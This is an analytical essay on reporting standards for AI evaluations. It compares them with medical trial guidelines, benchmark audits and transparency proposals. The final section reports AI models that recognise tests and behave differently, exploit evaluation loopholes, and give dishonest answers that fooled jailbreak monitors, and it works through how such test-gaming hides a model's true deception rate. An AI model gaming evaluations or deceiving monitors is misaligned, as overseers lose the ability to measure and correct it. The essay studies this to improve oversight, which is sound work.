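| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | Which of 100 items a company discloses about itself and its main model | 13 companies |
| *EvalCards* (Dhar and colleagues) | No score; the researchers fill in a form from public documents and mark what they can't find | 3 models |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Which basic details accompany each published score | 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results |

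The Index has appeared three times since 2023. In the 2025 edition, companies scored 40.69 out of 100 on average. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Two people scored every item for every company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies then had a chance to respond, and they clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 items each, which raised their scores by almost 10 points.

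A company's total score on the Index is a poor measure of its safety testing. Only five of the 100 items are about risks, compared with nine about computing and its environmental effects and 12 about how the company got its data. OpenAI earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards, but none for computing. For a reader interested in safety, the scores for risks and safeguards are more useful than the total.

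### The gaps they found

Companies publish test scores far more often than they publish the materials needed to check them. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies disclosed tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun those tests. Only IBM did so for its tests of risk. No company disclosed how much of its test material overlapped with its training data, so readers couldn't judge how much this overlap had raised the scores.

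The database behind *Evaluation Cards* has the same gap on a much larger scale. It groups results by model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* checks every test for the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, it also checks for details such as the limits on the run, and these were missing every time.

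Safety results are harder to find than capability results. According to Wan and colleagues, only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model for risks before release and published the results with it. Just three published any evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

Dhar and colleagues had similar trouble with individual models. They found no safety tests for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. Google's blog post on Gemini Flash 2.0 mentioned a review by an internal safety committee but gave no concrete findings. OLMo 2 is an unusually open model, but its developers reported only a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six sets of questions. A model could get that average by scoring about 97 on five sets and zero on the sixth, so the figure can't rule out a complete failure on one kind of risk.

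In the *Evaluation Cards* database, only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where there was more than one source, the paper reports a gap above its 5% threshold in 7.2% of combinations, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation. Anyone who quotes either figure should say what it is a percentage of.

### What a blank or a falling score can mean

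Information missing from a database may still appear in a published report. The median benchmark in *Evaluation Cards* has 10.7% of its documentation filled in, or about three of 28 fields. The project takes much of that information from an existing collection of benchmark descriptions, which covers 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the others may be well documented in papers that nobody has added. Similarly, a developer may have given a missing setting, such as temperature, in its own report. *Evaluation Cards* therefore gives no grades or pass marks, and its figures are better evidence of how easily readers can find information than of what developers have disclosed.

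Changes in scores over time are also hard to interpret when the test itself changes. The Index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress has reversed. But of the 100 items in 2025, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the others had become stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms. It now has to list the ones it specifically trained for, so it could publish the same text in both years and lose the point.

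The companies changed too. In 2024, all 14 submitted their own reports, which let them disclose new information in the process. In 2025, only seven of the 13 did. Part of the decline is probably real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its computing and energy use. The researchers could measure the rest by scoring the 2024 documents on the 2025 items.

### Why page count is a poor measure

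A report's length is a poor guide to its completeness, though it is easy to measure. A few sentences are often enough to meet a STREAM criterion, so a developer could fully describe one multiple-choice test in about three pages. A 15-page account of the same test could include charts comparing the model to its competitors and still omit who checked the answer key.

Much of a long report may cover topics that STREAM does not score. For example, Anthropic could delete all 40 pages on general capabilities from its September 2026 report without changing its STREAM score. Page counts are also not comparable across developers, because some put everything in one document and others spread it over several.

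Extra length can make a report less useful. Dhar and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that OpenAI's long and complex system cards are underused by the people who need them, including policymakers. Wan and colleagues' human searchers overlooked some items, which suggests that even specialists miss things. If readers treated length as a sign of quality, developers could easily add pages without adding evidence.

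A very short section is still a reason to look more closely, because three pages can't describe ten tests in full. The share of applicable criteria that each test meets, together with the number of tests, is a much better measure than length. Scoring every test takes hours, while checking the length takes seconds, but a reader with only half an hour can score the one test that the release decision depends on most.

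## Whether reporting standards make findings more credible

A reporting standard can make findings more credible by making reports more complete, helping people catch errors, and helping readers trust strong results more than weak ones. Suppose a standard leads a developer to disclose that nobody outside the company checked the answer key for its virology test. The report is more complete, but any mistakes in the key will remain until a virologist reviews it. Readers judge the result better only if the disclosure leads them to take the score less seriously.

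Most of the evidence is about completeness, and most of it comes from medicine.

### Completeness in medical journals

CONSORT, the guideline for reporting clinical trials, first appeared in 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials. In one of its main comparisons, journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than journals that didn't on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, and five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe properly how the researchers kept staff from knowing which group the next patient would join.

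These figures can't show that CONSORT caused the difference, because none of the evaluations was an experiment. Journals that endorse a guideline may have stricter editors. Three of the review's five authors led the CONSORT Group and a fourth worked for it, as they disclose. But a journal counted as an endorser even if it only recommended CONSORT in its instructions to authors, so firmer enforcement might achieve more.

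Two later teams tested enforcement in randomised experiments. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) had journals email some reviewers a list of ten important items to check for in the manuscript. They ran two experiments, one on the results of clinical trials and one on protocols, which are published plans for trials. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, by Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked each manuscript for eight items, then sent the authors a list of what was missing, with examples of how to write it.

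| Experiment | Manuscripts analysed | Items reported with the extra check | Items reported without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder to reviewers, trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Expert's list for authors (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 88% (7.01 of 8) | 71% (5.68 of 8) |

The reminders made little or no difference. The 95% intervals run from −2.6 to 8.0 points for trial results and from −5.2 to 6.3 points for protocols, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

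The expert's list did help, adding 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjustment for how complete the manuscripts were to begin with. But the experiment was very small, and the journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts before their authors could revise them. Blanco and colleagues scored each of these as eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. A rejected paper that had reported two items therefore counted as if it had reported six. Their reasoning may be right, but this scoring makes the size of the effect hard to interpret.

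The expert's method probably worked better because it was more specific. Reviewers can skip ten extra checks, but authors have a strong reason to supply missing details when they receive a list of them with the reviews that decide whether the paper is accepted.

Endorsing a standard would probably do less for AI companies' reports than it did for medical papers, because a journal can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, but nobody can stop a developer from posting an incomplete report on its own website. But there are only a dozen or so leading developers, so experts could realistically check every major report and send back a list of gaps, which is the approach with the best experimental support.

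### Trial registration and favourable results

Medicine also has evidence on whether stricter rules change the findings themselves. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%).

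All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome before publication. Researchers who don't have to name a main outcome in advance can measure several things and emphasise whichever turned out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related measure showed a significant benefit. If those researchers had been free to choose which result to emphasise, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

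That makes registration a plausible explanation, but Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer a cause. Because the trials all switched to registration at the same point, its effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

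Comparisons of registered and unregistered trials from the same period show smaller differences. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials had favourable results, compared with 64% of registered ones, though only 35 of the 425 trials were unregistered. Among 1,070 conference abstracts in *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016*, the figures were 73% for unregistered trials and 67% for registered ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reports almost no difference for acupuncture trials. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were just as likely as unregistered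 ones to favour the drug, perhaps because researchers registered the trials they expected to succeed.

The closest parallel to a company testing its own model is a drug company paying for a trial of its own drug. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, they can't explain the gap, so this is stronger evidence of bias than a comparison of different drugs would be. Selective publication was an important reason for the gap, and Oostrom thinks pre-registration may help.

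Pre-registration is likely to be weaker protection for AI tests than for drug trials. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and then register a threshold just above it, while a drug company can't secretly run a trial with thousands of patients first. Registration therefore gives little assurance unless someone else withholds the test questions until the developer has filed its plan.

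### The NeurIPS programme

The 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme is the closest thing to a test of these ideas within AI. The conference expected, but did not require, researchers to share their code if their accepted paper included experiments with a new algorithm. According to Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 75% in 2019.

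Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the policy. Another large conference, ICML, reached 67% the same year with a somewhat different policy, so researchers may already have been moving towards sharing code. The industry figures are still encouraging for company reports, because industry authors rarely shared code when they first submitted a paper, but most said they had shared it by the final version.

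The programme produced less evidence that anyone caught errors. In 5,298 survey responses, reviewers said that a paper came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of these cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the 5,298. The survey had no question about whether this voluntary checking revealed a mistake. Authors also had to complete a checklist, and 34% of reviewers found the answers useful. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

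In an attempt to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers, 63.5% of the results held up. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who doubted their own results may have been less willing to help, which would exaggerate the gap, but the difference still suggests that many papers left out something essential. Outsiders who can't question a developer's staff may have the same trouble with a model report.

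### Two benchmark corrections

Two well-known benchmarks turned out in 2026 to contain many mistakes. In February, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the company examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these (82 tasks) had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved all 500 tasks correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%.

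OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which would push scores up. The audit covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so it would have missed most tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because models would usually pass those.

The tasks were public, so anyone with the skill and time could have looked for these faults. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after paying software developers to screen the tasks, but did not publish the audit until 18 months later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

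Epoch's benchmark FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems, nearly all of them private. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to most of the problems, but few other outsiders could have checked them. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the second version, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43.

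Both cases are good evidence for inspection but much weaker evidence for reporting standards, because somebody had to work through individual questions and answers to find the faults. If a developer had reported a FrontierMath score in 2025 with every detail that STREAM requires of a benchmark, readers would have learned how many problems there were and how Epoch had checked the answers, but not that roughly two in five problems contained errors. A standard could still help by requiring a description of those checks, since a reader who learns that only one person reviewed each answer has a reason to ask for an audit.

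Publishing SWE-bench Verified let outsiders inspect it but also let its tasks get into training data. FrontierMath was kept private, which limited that problem but left almost all the checking to the organisation that wrote it and the company that paid for it.

### Trust in proportion to the evidence

More detail in a report could help readers tell strong evidence from weak, or it could just make them more confident in both. To find out, researchers could write a sparse and a full report on each of two tests of the same capability, one strong and one weak, and ask readers how confident they are in the conclusion. The table gives invented results.

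| Version of the report | Confidence in the strong test | Confidence in the weak test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | 60% | 60% |
| Full, if readers use the details | 80% | 30% |
| Full, if the details only impress them | 80% | 80% |

A survey that asked only whether readers trusted the full reports more could miss this difference. In the last row, the standard made readers more confident in a bad test.

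The NeurIPS data can't show which of these happens. Reviewers who found the checklist useful gave papers higher scores, and Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre take this as a sign that it helps authors and reviewers. But reviewers may have found the checklist more useful when the paper was good, or a well-completed checklist may have made them more generous.

Complete reporting doesn't guarantee that experts will agree. In 2014, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, and one group rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

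Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should be able to form their own view from published evidence instead of relying on an evaluator's judgement. Cotra works at METR, though she writes in a personal capacity, and her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI. She thinks developers' claims about this risk are still too vague for anyone to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She expects three benefits:

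- Companies could learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which are rarely detailed enough to copy a safety method from.
- Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe too, but have much less to gain from moving fast.
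- Outsiders could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly one without anyone noticing.

The last of these benefits is the most convincing, because readers with enough evidence can notice when a verdict doesn't follow from it, even if they aren't better judges than the evaluator. The argument applies better to loss of control than to biological weapons, where the evidence itself is more often hazardous.

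Cotra admits that perfect transparency isn't possible, citing METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She still thinks a careful reader's interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". This seems too strong, because readers saw only selected excerpts and paraphrases of the transcripts. They could check the reasoning but not whether the excerpts were typical.

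### Box-ticking and selective reporting

Authors can complete a checklist without meeting its requirements. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to follow ARRIVE, a reporting guideline for animal research. None of the 18 came close to full compliance. Three included a completed checklist, but the checklists didn't match the papers. For example, some authors had marked the animals' health as "not relevant". *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* reports that papers in journals that supported the guideline were not significantly more complete than papers in journals that didn't.

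These are good reasons to distrust a developer's own statement that it meets a standard, but not to give up on standards, because results seem to depend on enforcement. The same study of animal research cites evidence that papers became more complete at ten Nature journals that made authors fill in a checklist. For AI reports, a sensible rule would be to ignore any claim of compliance that doesn't give the page where each item appears.

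Selective reporting is harder to deal with, since a checklist applies only to the tests a developer includes. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have tried several variants of a model on a general benchmark to get a better score, or compared their models with competitors' outdated results. They worry that the same could happen with safety tests, where developers would be tempted to report the lowest score.

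Suppose a model's true score on virology questions is 60%, and its developer tests it on ten different sets of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.9 points, and the lowest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true one, so the developer could expect a lowest score of about 52%. If it reported only that test, it could describe the test perfectly and include a correctly calculated confidence interval, and readers would still conclude that the model was safely below a 60% threshold.

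If a standard required developers to list abandoned tests too, a developer that wanted to report only one of its ten tests would have to lie to hide the other nine, and a whistleblower or auditor could expose the lie.

### Deadlines and premature standards

Developers also have to write these reports quickly. McCaslin and colleagues describe several in-house and outside teams working under intense time pressure before a launch, and any hour spent on paperwork could have been spent on testing.

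The medical experiment gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. The expert in the trial by Blanco and colleagues took an average of 87 minutes to check eight items, or about 11 minutes each. For a report on 30 multiple-choice tests, each with a human baseline, STREAM has 15 criteria that apply to each test separately and five that apply to the whole report, which makes 455 items. At 11 minutes each, that would take one person just over 80 hours, or two working weeks.

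That is small for a company that spends heavily on training a model, but it is a problem if the work starts three days before launch. Much of it could start earlier, because the number of questions, the answer key and the human baseline don't depend on the final model. A common template should also save time, since teams wouldn't have to decide what to include each time. It is probably better to leave the checking to trained staff than to the scientists who review the tests. Medical editors take this view in *A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence*, although they expect it to take moderate resources.

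A standard written now could also lock in poor methods. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to seize control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. If a standard required everyone to run such a benchmark, developers might work on raising their scores instead of looking for a better test.

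A reporting standard carries less of this risk than a testing standard, because a developer that invents a better test can still report how many questions it had and which model it was used on. Standards can also change, as CONSORT did in 2001 and 2010. Items about particular techniques are the most likely to go out of date, so a standard should give them a review date.

### Merck, Volkswagen and models that recognise tests

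McCaslin and colleagues use industrial scandals to argue for stronger transparency in AI. Two of their cases, Merck's painkiller Vioxx and Volkswagen's diesel cars, involved very different failures, and a reporting standard would have helped much more with one than the other.

In 2000, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a large trial of Vioxx. The paper left out three heart attacks among patients taking the drug. In 2005, the journal's editors revealed that at least two of the authors had known about them months before publication. The CONSORT reporting standard already existed, so having a standard was not enough. A rule that the paper must account for every serious event up to a date registered in advance would have made the omission a plain violation. Enforcing that rule would also have required someone to compare the paper with the trial's records, which the US drug regulator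 could have done because it had fuller data. For AI, this suggests giving a regulator or auditor the raw results and asking whether the public report matches them.

Almost no reporting standard would have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company's software detected when a car was in a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. A report could have given the exact car, equipment, procedure and readings, and another laboratory could have reproduced the readings. The evidence against the company came from researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

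AI models may behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed them to. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a related case in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor researchers tried for detecting jailbreaks from a model's output. They present reproducibility as the standard way to find and correct such distortions. Reproducing a study can help if another team changes the test, but repeating the same test on a model that recognises it will probably give the same misleading result.

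A report can help readers correct part of the error that arises when a model recognises it is being tested. Suppose a model deceives users in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of test conversations. It will deceive users in 5% of the remaining 20%, so the measured rate will be 1%. If the report gives the 80% figure, a reader can divide 1% by 0.2 to recover the true rate of 5%.

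But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it mentions this only half the time, the report will give a recognition rate of 40% instead of 80%. A reader who divides 1% by 0.6 will get about 1.7%, a third of the true rate. To find the rest of the gap, someone has to measure the model in ordinary use, as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Developers can do this for deception by examining a sample of real conversations. They can't wait to see whether someone uses a model to build a weapon, so for those risks they need tests that are much harder to tell from real requests.
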